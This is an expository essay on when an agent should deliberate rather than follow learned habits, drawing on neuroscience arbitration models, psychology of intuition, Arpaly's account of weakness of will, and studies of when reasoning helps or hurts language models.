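The commuter went back to road A because she chose between methods by the average reward each had earned, and those averages were out of date. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, an agent instead compares the likely benefit of planning with the reward lost while thinking. An agent could also plan when its cached values have become inaccurate, when two quick responses conflict, or after a set number of actions. These rules need different information and fail in different circumstances.

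### Comparing uncertainty

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain gives control to whichever method estimates an action's value with less uncertainty. In their simulations, each method keeps a range of plausible values for every action, and the method with the narrower range controls that action.

Planning is more certain early in training, but practice does not remove the errors that its search adds. Suppose that after n trips the commuter's cached value has a variance of 9/n and her planned value has a variance of 1/n + 0.5, where the 0.5 comes from shortcuts in the search. After 4 trips the variances are 2.25 and 0.75, so she plans. They are equal at 16 trips. After 100 trips they are 0.09 and 0.51, so she uses the cached value.

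This explains why well-trained rats may keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want but visit the food tray less. The tray is only one step from the food, so planning a visit takes less search and adds less error. Planning can therefore still control tray visits after caching has taken over lever pressing.

This rule shares a weakness with Keramati and colleagues' model. After hundreds of trips, the variance of road A's cached value is tiny, and the notice does not change it. If she wonders whether the toll applies to her car, the notice even makes her planned value less certain. She could give old trips less weight, so that the cached value's variance never became so small, but she would then plan more often on ordinary evenings too. (Haas needs a rule with this weakness, since it allows cached values to win when the agent judges another option better.)

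### Estimating reliability from prediction errors

Tracking a full range of values takes a lot of calculation, perhaps more than the rule saves. In 2014 Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed a measure that needs less calculation, called reliability, which depends on how far off each method's recent predictions have been. Caching predicts rewards, so its errors are the reward prediction errors already used to correct cached values. Planning also has to predict which situation comes next, so its errors are *state prediction errors*, such as an unexpected diversion on a familiar road.

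Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, use a version that treats both kinds of error in the same way. The agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of each method's errors:

Ω ← Ω + η(|δ| − Ω)

Here δ is the latest error and η sets how quickly the average changes. If δ_max is the largest possible error, the method's reliability is

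χ = (δ_max − Ω) / δ_max

Two rates then determine how control moves. Control shifts from caching to planning at rate α, which falls as caching becomes more reliable. It shifts back at rate β, which falls as planning becomes more reliable:

α = A₁ / (1 + exp(B₁ χ_caching))

β = A₂ / (1 + exp(B₂ χ_planning))

The constants A and B set the maximum rates and how sharply they respond to reliability. If P is the weight on planning, it changes at the rate

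dP/dt = α(1 − P) − βP

and settles at α/(α + β) if the reliabilities stay the same. The agent then averages the planned and cached values of each action, using P as the weight. Neither method has to win outright, as one does under Haas's rule.

Suppose the commuter's largest possible error is 10, the two As are equal, and both Bs are 10. After months of uneventful trips, her average reward error is 0.5, so caching has a reliability of 0.95. Occasional diversions keep the reliability of planning at 0.85. The weight on planning settles at 0.27. On the first evening of the toll, road A is worth 2 by planning and 10 by caching, for a weighted average of 7.8. Road B is worth 7 by both methods, so she takes road A and pays the toll, even though her planning already accounts for it.

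The toll produces an error of 8. With η at 0.1, her average error rises to 1.25, the reliability of caching falls to 0.875, and the weight on planning rises to 0.44. Road A's cached value also drops to 9.2, so its weighted average is now 6.0 and she takes road B on the second evening. She has paid one toll instead of the five she would pay by caching alone. If η were 0.02, her long record of success would influence her for longer, and she would pay the toll twice.

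However, her trips on road B gradually undo the correction. Each is worth 7, as her cached value predicts, so the reliability of caching recovers. Road A's cached value is still 9.2, because she has not driven there. By the eighth evening, the weight on planning has fallen to 0.30 and road A's weighted average is just above road B's 7, so she makes the mistake of taking road A again. This happens because she keeps a single reliability for all her cached values, so accurate predictions about road B restore her trust in an outdated value for road A. Keeping a separate reliability for each road would prevent this.

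The estimate for planning also has a gap, because state prediction errors reveal her mistakes about where a road leads but not about what the trip is worth. If she misread the size of the toll, she could plan badly every evening without making any state prediction errors.

Experiments on rats fit the general idea. In one, rats learned to turn towards food from the same starting arm of a cross-shaped maze. The experimenters then started them from the opposite arm. Early in training, most rats went to where the food had been, but after long training most repeated the old turn, which took them to the wrong arm. Geerts and colleagues' model shows the same shift because the errors in its cached values shrink with practice. But it also has a built-in bias towards the method that needs less computation, so reliability does not explain the whole shift.

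In another experiment, rats swam to a hidden platform at a fixed distance and direction from a landmark. The experimenters moved both at the start of each session. Healthy rats first searched where the platform had been, while rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that supports mental maps, reached it sooner on the first trial. After each move, the map was out of date, but the learned response to the landmark was still correct. In the simulations, the errors of the landmark response fell over the sessions, and it rightly gained control.

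The second method in these simulations was a *successor representation* rather than a full planner. It stores predictions of the places the agent will visit later. It can adjust at once when a reward moves, but not when a path closes.

### Tasks that are both complex and uncertain

Reliability does not measure how much work planning requires. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) therefore varied complexity and uncertainty separately in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*. On each trial, 24 people saw how much money three colours of token were worth, then made two choices to try to get one. The second choice had two options in simple blocks and four in complex ones. An action had its usual result 90% of the time in predictable blocks, while in unpredictable blocks two results were equally likely.

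The researchers expected complexity to overload planning and push people towards cached values. They compared 117 versions of the arbitration model, and the one that fitted best implied the opposite. It multiplies the rate of shifting to planning by a complexity term z:

α = A₁z / (1 + exp(B₁ χ_caching))

The variable z is 1 in simple blocks and 2 in complex ones, so complexity doubles the rate. People's choices were also closer to an ideal planner's in complex blocks than in simple ones, after a correction for the number of options.

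When the task was both complex and unpredictable, however, people relied more on cached values. Kim and colleagues suggest that people make the extra effort of planning only as long as it improves their choices. The evidence for this interaction (p = 0.039 for the fitted weight on planning) is weaker than the evidence for the separate effects of complexity and uncertainty. That weight is also inferred from a model, because how much a person plans can't be observed directly.

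The finding appears to conflict with Kool and colleagues' experiments, in which people planned less when they had to think two steps ahead. But the extra options gave caching more values to learn from the same number of trials, so complexity may have increased planning by making caching worse. A rule that reduces planning whenever a task gets harder would not account for this effect.

### When the reliability estimate may be wrong

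People with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat actions such as washing or checking even when they see no good reason to. One theory attributes this to unusually strong habits, but they could also rely on learned responses because they don't trust their planning. Kim, Lee and colleagues compared these explanations in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024) by giving a similar task to 30 patients and 30 healthy people. Sometimes only coins of one colour earned points, which favours planning, and sometimes any coin did, which favours caching.

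Planning had less weight in the fitted model for patients than for the healthy group. The patients earned less when only one colour counted and actions had predictable results, the conditions in which planning helps most. The groups did equally well in the blocks that most favoured caching. In the model, the difference came from the patients' greater uncertainty about planning, with no significant difference between the groups in uncertainty about cached values.

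Brain scans gave some support to this account. A region of the prefrontal cortex that tracked the reliability of planning responded less in the patients. When planning should have taken over, this region was also less strongly coupled with the putamen, which is involved in learned responses. Patients with the weakest coupling tended to have the most severe compulsions (r = −0.57).

Patients may distrust their planning because it really is less accurate, or because they underestimate it. The scans showed no difference between groups in the brain's response to prediction errors themselves, which fits the second possibility but doesn't establish it. Most of the patients were also taking antidepressants, and the model treats caching as habit, although the two may be separate. If patients do underestimate their planning, evidence that their plans work might help them more than trying to weaken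 a habit.

A reliability estimate can also change too quickly. In *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, Heo, Sung and Lee (2021) gave a similar task to 63 people, who also answered a questionnaire about symptoms of depression. People with more symptoms earned less (r = −0.58). In the fitted model, each reward prediction error changed their estimates of caching's reliability more. Brain data from 28 of the participants also suggested less stable estimates. Nobody in the study had a clinical diagnosis, so the result may not apply to people with depressive illness.

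The commuter's example shows how such sensitivity could cause bad choices. At η = 0.5, one evening of heavy traffic that makes road A worth 2 would cut the reliability of caching from 0.95 to 0.58, although nothing lasting had changed. At η = 0.02, that evening would have little effect, but so would the first toll. No single value of η suits both chance and lasting change, because after one bad trip the agent cannot tell which has happened.

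### Conflict between quick responses

Accuracy rules need a record of past errors, which someone facing a new problem may not have. In many dual-process theories, people instead switch to slow, careful thinking when they notice a conflict between a quick answer and a better one. The psychologist Wim De Neys has asked how this could work. If only slow thinking can produce the better answer, a person must already be thinking slowly to notice the conflict. If slow thinking runs all the time to check for conflicts, quick thinking saves no effort. The same question applies to Dewey's account of weakness of will, in which a feeling that something is wrong prompts slow thinking (System 2).

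In a 2023 model, De Neys proposes that quick thinking can produce more than one response. A person may have quick impulses towards both the right and the wrong answer, and feels uncertain when the two are about equally strong. If the uncertainty passes a threshold, she starts to deliberate. Deliberation changes the strength of the responses, and she stops once the uncertainty falls below the threshold again.

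A simple formula illustrates the idea. If two responses have strengths s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1, let the uncertainty be

U = 1 − |s₁ − s₂|

Suppose the commuter deliberates when U is above 0.6. On an ordinary evening, road A has a strength of 0.9 and road B 0.2, so U is 0.3 and she turns without thinking. After she reads the notice, seeing the fork reminds her of the toll, and road B rises to 0.7. U is now 0.8, so she starts to plan. As she pictures the booth, road A falls to 0.2 and road B rises to 0.8. U drops to 0.4, and she takes road B.

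The main evidence comes from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In experiments by De Neys and his colleagues, people answered each problem twice, first under a strict deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, then with no time limit. People who got the final answer right had often given it the first time. Those who got it wrong were often less confident than on similar problems without a tempting wrong answer, which suggests that they sensed a conflict.

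These results make it plausible that a quick process can detect a conflict, but they do not show that the difference in strength starts deliberation. The puzzles also test arithmetic and logic, which most participants had practised at school, whereas someone who has just read about a toll may have no quick response based on it. If road B stays at 0.2, then U stays at 0.3 and she pays the toll without hesitating. A conflict rule can therefore fail when the learned response is most dominant.

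The rule can also start deliberation that is not worth the effort. A shopper who likes two yoghurts equally has a U of 1, although she loses almost nothing by picking either. It works better if the threshold depends on the stakes, but then something has to estimate the stakes quickly.

### Planning on a schedule

The commuter could avoid these estimates by reviewing her route after a fixed number of trips. Suppose that once in every 50 trips, on average, a change like the toll makes her usual road worth 5 less than the alternative. A review always finds the better road, but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. If she reviews before every fifth trip, she loses 0.2 per trip to planning. After each change, she takes the worse road for two trips on average, which adds another 0.2. The total loss is 0.4 per trip.

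If she reviewed before every trip, she would lose 1 per trip. If she never reviewed and left her cached values to adjust, she would make five bad trips after each change and lose 0.5 per trip on average. The best schedule depends on how often the world changes, which she may not know.

A schedule has the advantage that the learned response cannot suppress it. An outdated cached value may look reliable, but the review still happens on the fifth trip. But she ignores evidence between reviews. If she reads the notice the day after a review, she should not wait four more trips before thinking about it.

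### Teaching a language model when to plan

Engineers face this choice with agents built on large language models, which act by writing text. A common approach, ReAct, prompts the model to reason before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents do better if they plan only some of the time. At each step, their agent wrote either an action alone or a new plan followed by an action. It kept the latest plan in its context until it wrote another.

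They define the benefit of planning as the expected improvement in future reward from replacing the existing plan. Against this they set three costs:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first is the cost of writing the plan, in proportion to its length in tokens, the pieces of words that a model writes. The second is the time lost, which was zero in their experiments because the games waited for the agent. The third is the cost of changing course too often:

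C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. If Q is 0.6, the penalty is 0.4k for planning at every step and 0.1k for planning at every fourth step. The researchers did not calculate this penalty in training. They expected frequent changes of plan to lower the agent's score without it.

Paglieri and colleagues first tested a 70-billion-parameter model on two games without training it on either. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and survives attacks. In the other game, it must find a path through a network while seeing only the part nearby. In both, the model did best when it planned at intervals. In the network game, planning at every step made it return most often to the point it had just left. It also doubled back a lot when it never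 planned, so some planning made its movements more consistent.

The best interval depended on the model and the task. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network game with frequent planning than with none, perhaps because the game was easy enough for it without plans. In Crafter, Gemini sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its own reasoning, so the format caused some of the drop in performance.

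Telling the model to "plan only when necessary", instead of at a fixed interval, did not work reliably, and models often planned at every step or never. The researchers therefore trained the 8-billion-parameter model in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, using 16 different planning prompts. It then played Crafter itself and learned from reward. The table gives the main results.

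| Agent | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no training on the game | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no training on the game | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no training on the game | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reward only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reward only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
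| 8B, imitation then reward | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation then reward | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The fully trained small model scored 0.387, slightly above the large model's best of 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. But the large model had no training on the game, so this comparison mixes the effects of better timing and practice. The comparison between the two fully trained small models is more informative. The one that could plan scored 0.387, and the one that never planned scored 0.298. Imitation was essential, because without it, being able to plan made the small model worse.

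Training on reward also improved the timing. As rated by another language model, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% after imitation alone, and replaced another 41% for good reasons, such as the arrival of a monster, up from 35%. The agent neither finished the other 39% nor had a good reason to drop them, so its timing was still far from ideal.

Agents trained to decide when to plan can also end up planning rarely or not at all. In early experiments, the researchers penalised invalid actions, long responses and frequent planning, and agents often stopped planning altogether. In a later test, a model allowed to move further from its starting behaviour came to plan only once, at the beginning of each game. Holding it too close to that behaviour prevented it from learning to avoid invalid actions.

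In another test, penalizing agents for each token of planning made them plan less but barely changed their scores. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that trained agents had absorbed the planning into their learned policy. The result would be the same if explicit plans had stopped helping in a familiar game. Either way, an agent that has learned not to plan in one environment may be badly prepared when that environment changes, as the commuter was.

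Explicit plans are also useful because people can replace them. With plans written by a person, the trained agent took about 20 attempts to collect a diamond, the hardest achievement in Crafter, which it never managed alone. An overseer can redirect an agent this way only if the agent still follows written plans.

### Choosing between a direct answer and reasoning

Developers also train models to decide whether to reason before answering a question. The reasoning may be arithmetic or fact-checking rather than planning, but the decision has the same structure. AdaptThink, a method Jiajie Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the model a small bonus for answering directly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is 0.05. If the model is right 90% of the time with reasoning and 88% without, it earns an average of 0.90 by reasoning and 0.93 by answering directly. If it is right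 only 60% of the time without reasoning, it earns more by reasoning.

The method also makes the model answer both with and without reasoning during training. Otherwise, a model that always reasons would never discover which questions it can answer without it. On three sets of mathematics problems, AdaptThink cut the length of a small model's answers by about half and slightly raised its accuracy.

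Thinkless, another method from 2025, has the model begin each answer with a marker for either a short answer or long reasoning. Gongfan Fang and colleagues found that ordinary training could make the model stop using one of the markers early on. The marker is a single token and the answer may contain thousands, so the choice of marker had too little influence on training. They gave the choice and the answer separate weights in training, and the model then used long reasoning 50% to 90% less often on several mathematics tests. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so it is unclear how well either method would work where nobody knows the right answer.

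Commercial systems make similar choices. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a router that sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI trains it partly on which answers users prefer and when they switch models themselves. These signals can be misleading if users prefer a quick, fluent answer without noticing that it is wrong. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had broken for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

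Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a setting called adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether to reason and for how long. Developers can adjust how readily it reasons by setting an effort level. At the default level the model almost always reasons, while at lower levels it may skip reasoning on simple requests. To measure how well the model chooses, an evaluator would have to run the same requests with and without reasoning, then count two kinds of mistake, direct answers that reasoning would have corrected and reasoning that changed nothing.

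### Matching the rule to the conditions

No experiment has compared all these rules on the same tasks, so the pairings in the table are inferences from how each rule works. An agent can also combine the rules. The commuter might follow her cached values most evenings, review her route once a month, and plan immediately whenever she reads a notice about either road.

| World | Cost of errors | Time available | Suitable rule | Main risk |
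|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Low | Little | Follow the learned response | Missing a rare change |
| Stable | High | Ample | Plan before any action that is hard to reverse | Replacing a good response with a faulty plan |
| Changes often, with quick feedback | Low | Some | Compare reliability, with a separate estimate for each action | Reacting too slowly to change, or too quickly to chance |
| Changes without warning, with slow feedback | Moderate | Ample | Plan on a schedule | A change just after a review |
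| Changes with a clear warning | Moderate or high | Some | Plan when the warning arrives, and store the conclusion | Forgetting the conclusion at the moment of choice |
| New problem with no record of errors | High | Some | Plan when quick responses conflict | One dominant response that meets no rival |
| Many similar tasks with checkable results | Low during training | Limited in use | Train the agent to decide when to plan | Learning to plan always or never |
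| Changes often | High | Almost none | Plan in advance and practise the new response | A situation that the plan did not cover |

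## Recognising when the learned response is the better guide

If the commuter is likely enough to misread a toll notice, planning can leave her worse off even when it takes no time or effort. Her model of the roads may also be wrong, while her learned response draws on better information. Before she overrides that response, she needs some way to tell whether it is a better guide than her plan.

### Planning with a wrong model

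Return to the months before the toll, when her trips had taught her to value road A at 10 and road B at 7. Suppose she looks at a map and sees that road B is shorter, and works out that it should be worth 11. But on half of all evenings a factory shift ends as she drives past, and the extra traffic costs her 8. She has put these delays down to bad luck, so her model leaves the factory out. The true average for road B is

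0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (11 − 8) = 7

Planning sends her down road B, and she loses an average of 3 per trip. Her cached value for the road is right because it comes from trips when she sat in the traffic. It reflects the factory's effect, although she has never identified the cause.

More careful arithmetic would not help, because the same model would give 11 again. Comparing more options could make things worse. Suppose she considers five back roads, each really worth 7, and her prediction for each is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one road looks worth 11 is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. She would almost always leave road A for a worse road. A planner that picks the highest prediction tends to pick one that is too high. Cached values based on only a few trips have the same problem, but their errors shrink with more trips.

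The commuter will meet the traffic on road B and can then correct her model, but some false predictions prevent the experience that would correct them. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a language-model agent that wrongly reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching. In another case, the agent tried to solve a computational problem entirely in its written reasoning and got it wrong, while the same agent without reasoning correctly used a coding tool. These are selected failures, so they do not show how often reasoning misleads such agents.

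### When to trust an expert's intuition

Professionals face a similar choice between a practised intuition and a worked-out answer. Gary Klein studied experts who decide well under pressure, while Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn those cues.

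Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses recognised life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Interviewers identified the cues by asking about particular cases. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so someone reasoning from adult medicine could have overruled a correct intuition. Such interviews are better for finding cues than for counting false alarms, so they do not show how accurate the nurses were overall.

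Picking individual shares fails the first condition. If public information could predict how a share will do, its price would already reflect that information. Even a trader with decades of practice has had almost nothing stable to learn. Long-term political forecasting has the same problem. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

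People can learn the wrong lesson from practice when the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue but did not wash his hands afterward, so he infected the next patient and his predictions kept coming true.

The physician would have felt confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. A person's general reputation is not much better, because skill is specific to the task. An auditor may be expert at judging accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud.

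When an intuition fails these conditions, thinking harder about the case may not lead to a better judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgement with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from treating identical cases identically, which people often fail to do. When cues are weak, someone who distrusts her intuition may do better to set a rule in advance than to deliberate about each case.

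### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

People do worse at some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In a 1990 experiment, people who described a face were later worse at recognising it than people who had not. A large replication in 2014 confirmed the effect, though it was much weaker when people described the face immediately after seeing it. People can also learn to recognise letter strings that follow a hidden grammar without being able to state its rules. In some studies, though not all, telling them to look for rules makes them worse at it. When most examples fit a simple pattern but a few do not, people who try to explain the examples learn the exceptions more slowly.

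In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) turned six such tasks into tests for language models and compared direct answers with answers given after written, step-by-step reasoning. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and several of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

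| Task | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a letter string fits a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Find the same person's face among five similar ones | 64% | 51.2% |
| Learn ten labels that include exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Judge whether two statements conflict | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Estimate a water level in a tilted cup | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best flat when one is clearly better | 80% | 87% |

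The labelling task shows how reasoning can replace a good response with one based on a less accurate model of the task. Each vehicle had a licence plate that identified it and another feature that predicted its label 80% of the time. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned all ten labels in two or three rounds. With reasoning, it averaged only eight out of ten after 15 rounds, as if it were following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. Telling it to match licence plates removed the disadvantage.

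On a sample of the grammar problems, o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94% when answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o's own score fell 23 points when it reasoned before answering, which is better evidence that reasoning can hurt performance on this task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score did not change significantly when it did the same.

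Deliberation also makes people worse at the last three tasks, but it did not consistently hurt the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models know more formal logic than the people in the original experiment and can keep track of every fact about the flats. The human finding about flats may itself be wrong, since a large 2015 replication found no advantage for people who were distracted from thinking about their choice. Human failures are therefore a useful hint about where reasoning might hurt a model, but each case needs its own test.

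Later models still have some of these problems. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities as distractions, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the researchers let it reason for longer. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. But the researchers had not set those lengths, and R1 may have written more when its reasoning had already gone wrong. The drop did not appear when they set the length.

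In another of their tasks, models had to predict students' grades. With longer reasoning, several made a mistake like the commuter's with the map, moving from reasonable assumptions to features that sounded relevant but predicted little. Showing the models a few examples with known grades largely corrected this.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted models at each step of their reasoning and made them answer. One open model, MM-Eureka, scored 75.8% on a set of questions about images without reasoning and 76.4% with it. It would have scored 86% if it had stopped the first time it reached the right answer. Stopping there requires already knowing the answer, and repeated interruptions give lucky guesses more chances to count. But across the models, losing a correct answer was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones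 (11%), where lucky guesses are easier, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the losses. Cutting the reasoning short did not prevent them.

Reasoning also helps little when a question depends on a fact that the model either knows or does not. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5, on such questions. For most of them, longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also gave more false answers, and 95% of the new ones on that set were to questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. A model cannot work out someone's birthday from general principles, so further reasoning mostly made gpt-oss-20b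 more willing to guess.

Reasoning is still a reasonable default. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that, across 1,037 law-school admission questions, reasoning corrected 38 of GPT-5's answers and turned 3 correct answers into wrong ones. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical events, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 48.9% to 60.6%, but the smallest model tested did worse with it.

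Whether reasoning helps recent models still depends on the type of question. *BrainBench* (2026), whose tests included Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended reasoning helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions and everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when it had one example to follow. Reasoning made almost no difference to Google's Gemma4-31B on four of the tasks.

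The right amount of reasoning also varies. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. The best length was shorter for more capable models. This is compatible with the astronomy results, because a stronger model may gain more from reasoning while needing less of it.

### Can it be rational to act against one's better judgement?

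The philosopher Nomy Arpaly makes a broader case for trusting reactions that conflict with deliberation. She argued in a 2000 paper, and again in her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, that weakness of will, which philosophers usually regard as irrational, can be more rational than following one's judgement.

Arpaly's starting point is that a person's better judgement can be a poor response to her evidence, while her feelings may respond to evidence she has not consciously considered. In one of Arpaly's examples, Emily believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she feels restless and unhappy on the course. Her feelings respond to real signs that it does not suit her. She leaves on an impulse and thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly thinks leaving was the more rational choice, because Emily had good reasons to go and those reasons moved her, even though she did not recognise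 them as reasons.

The best-known case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, but he has grown up believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him, and he decides to turn Jim in. Then he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves and can't go through with it. He tells them the man on his raft is white and lets them believe there is smallpox aboard. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

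Jonathan Bennett, who brought the case into philosophy in 1974, saw it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She thinks his time on the river with Jim has shown him that Jim is a person like himself, and that he acts on this without ever putting it into words. Her main purpose is to show that Huck deserves moral praise, but his case has the same structure as Emily's, because he responds to good reasons that he ignores when he judges what to do.

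A critic can reply that Huck has no way to know this, because a sound reaction and a prejudice may feel the same. An employer who is uneasy about a job applicant may have noticed signs of dishonesty, or she may dislike his accent. If she cannot tell which, she needs to check her reaction by deliberating. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence supports this reply, since the strength of her unease would not show whether it was sound.

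Arpaly can accept much of it. She distinguishes an account of what makes an action rational from a manual for people who want to act rationally. Suppose someone's reaction and judgement favour different options, only one of which is right, and the judgement is right in 70 of 100 such conflicts. If the person cannot tell the cases apart, a good rule for the manual is to follow judgement, which leads to 30 mistakes instead of 70. But in those 30 cases the reaction favoured the better option, and if it did so for good reasons, the person would have acted more rationally by giving in to it.

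The reply also assumes that deliberation can expose a prejudice. Apsel and Jones (2026) offer some support for this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked models to pair words with social groups, such as career and family words with men's and women's names. A score of 1 meant every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 meant no bias. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 showed no significant change.

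Reasoning did not reduce similar associations with words unrelated to social groups, so it does not seem to correct learned associations in general. A plausible explanation is that reasoning brings a model's answers closer to the explicit standards its developers trained into it, which include avoiding stereotypes.

If people's deliberation works in a similar way, it will catch a prejudice only when their explicit standards are better than their reactions. Huck's standards were worse than his reactions, and he deliberated using the same beliefs about property that had made him feel guilty. More thought of the same kind would have strengthened the case for turning Jim in.

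He could have learned more by asking where each view came from. His sense of Jim as a person came from living with him, while his belief that Jim was property came from the adults around him. The employer's dislike of an accent might fail the same check. She may have picked it up from other people, and if she never hires anyone with that accent, she won't see evidence against it. The critic is right that people need to check their reactions, but they need to check their judgement in the same way.

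### Questions to ask before overriding

The commuter can first ask whether she learned her response under present conditions. She learned to value road A when it was free, so the toll gives her a good reason to distrust the response. The map gives her no such reason, because road B has not changed since she learned its value. Even an expert's response can be out of date. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose experience has not prepared them for a skyscraper with structural supports that have lost their heat shielding.

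She should also ask whether her feedback was accurate. On each journey she found out promptly how long the road took, including any delays she could not explain. Other people get feedback that is late, as smokers do, or one-sided. A loan officer, for example, never finds out whether the people she turned away would have repaid. Long practice does little to make responses learned from such feedback trustworthy.

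Finally, she should ask which factors in her planning are not already reflected in the learned response. Suppose she remembers that road A is often congested and lowers its cached value from 10 to 6, so road B looks better at 7. But she learned the 10 by driving in that congestion, so she has counted it twice. The toll on road A, however, began this morning, so none of her past trips included it. She can subtract its full cost of 8 from the 10, which leaves 2, and take road B.

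A learned response can reflect past reasoning as well as experience. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models trained with written reasoning maintained their performance on the task after researchers removed the reasoning. Repeating familiar reasoning may therefore add nothing, but a new fact can justify overriding even a highly practised response.

If she still cannot tell which is right, she can test the plan before relying on it. Klein recommends a *premortem*, in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. Before switching to road B because of the map, the commuter might write that her earlier trips there were slow, and wonder what the map left out. She could then take the road on a few evenings when getting home late doesn't matter, and compare those trips with the 11 she predicted.

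## Checking whether planning repeats the learned errors

Suppose the commuter has good reason to distrust her learned response, so she plans her route. She may still choose the right road and then take the wrong one, or her planning may lead her back to the old mistake. Nobody can follow every option to its end, so planners use learned evaluations to decide which options to examine and to estimate the outcomes beyond the point where they stop. If those evaluations are wrong, planning can repeat the error.

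For example, suppose the commuter has read the toll notice but plans only as far as the junction before the toll booth. For the rest of the trip she uses the junction's cached value, which is still 10. She therefore values road A at 10 and road B at 7, and takes road A. If she had planned one step further, she would have counted the toll and valued road A at 2.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, call this method "plan-until-habit". They describe a three-step planning task in which people had either 2 seconds or 0.7 seconds to plan. Both groups planned part of the way and used cached values for the rest, and the group with less time stopped planning sooner. Planning further ahead reduces the cached value's weight, but that weight can fall slowly. If each step of delay reduces a reward's worth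 by 5%, as in their simulations, a cached value still has about 90% of its weight after two steps and 60% after ten.

### Options that begin with a loss

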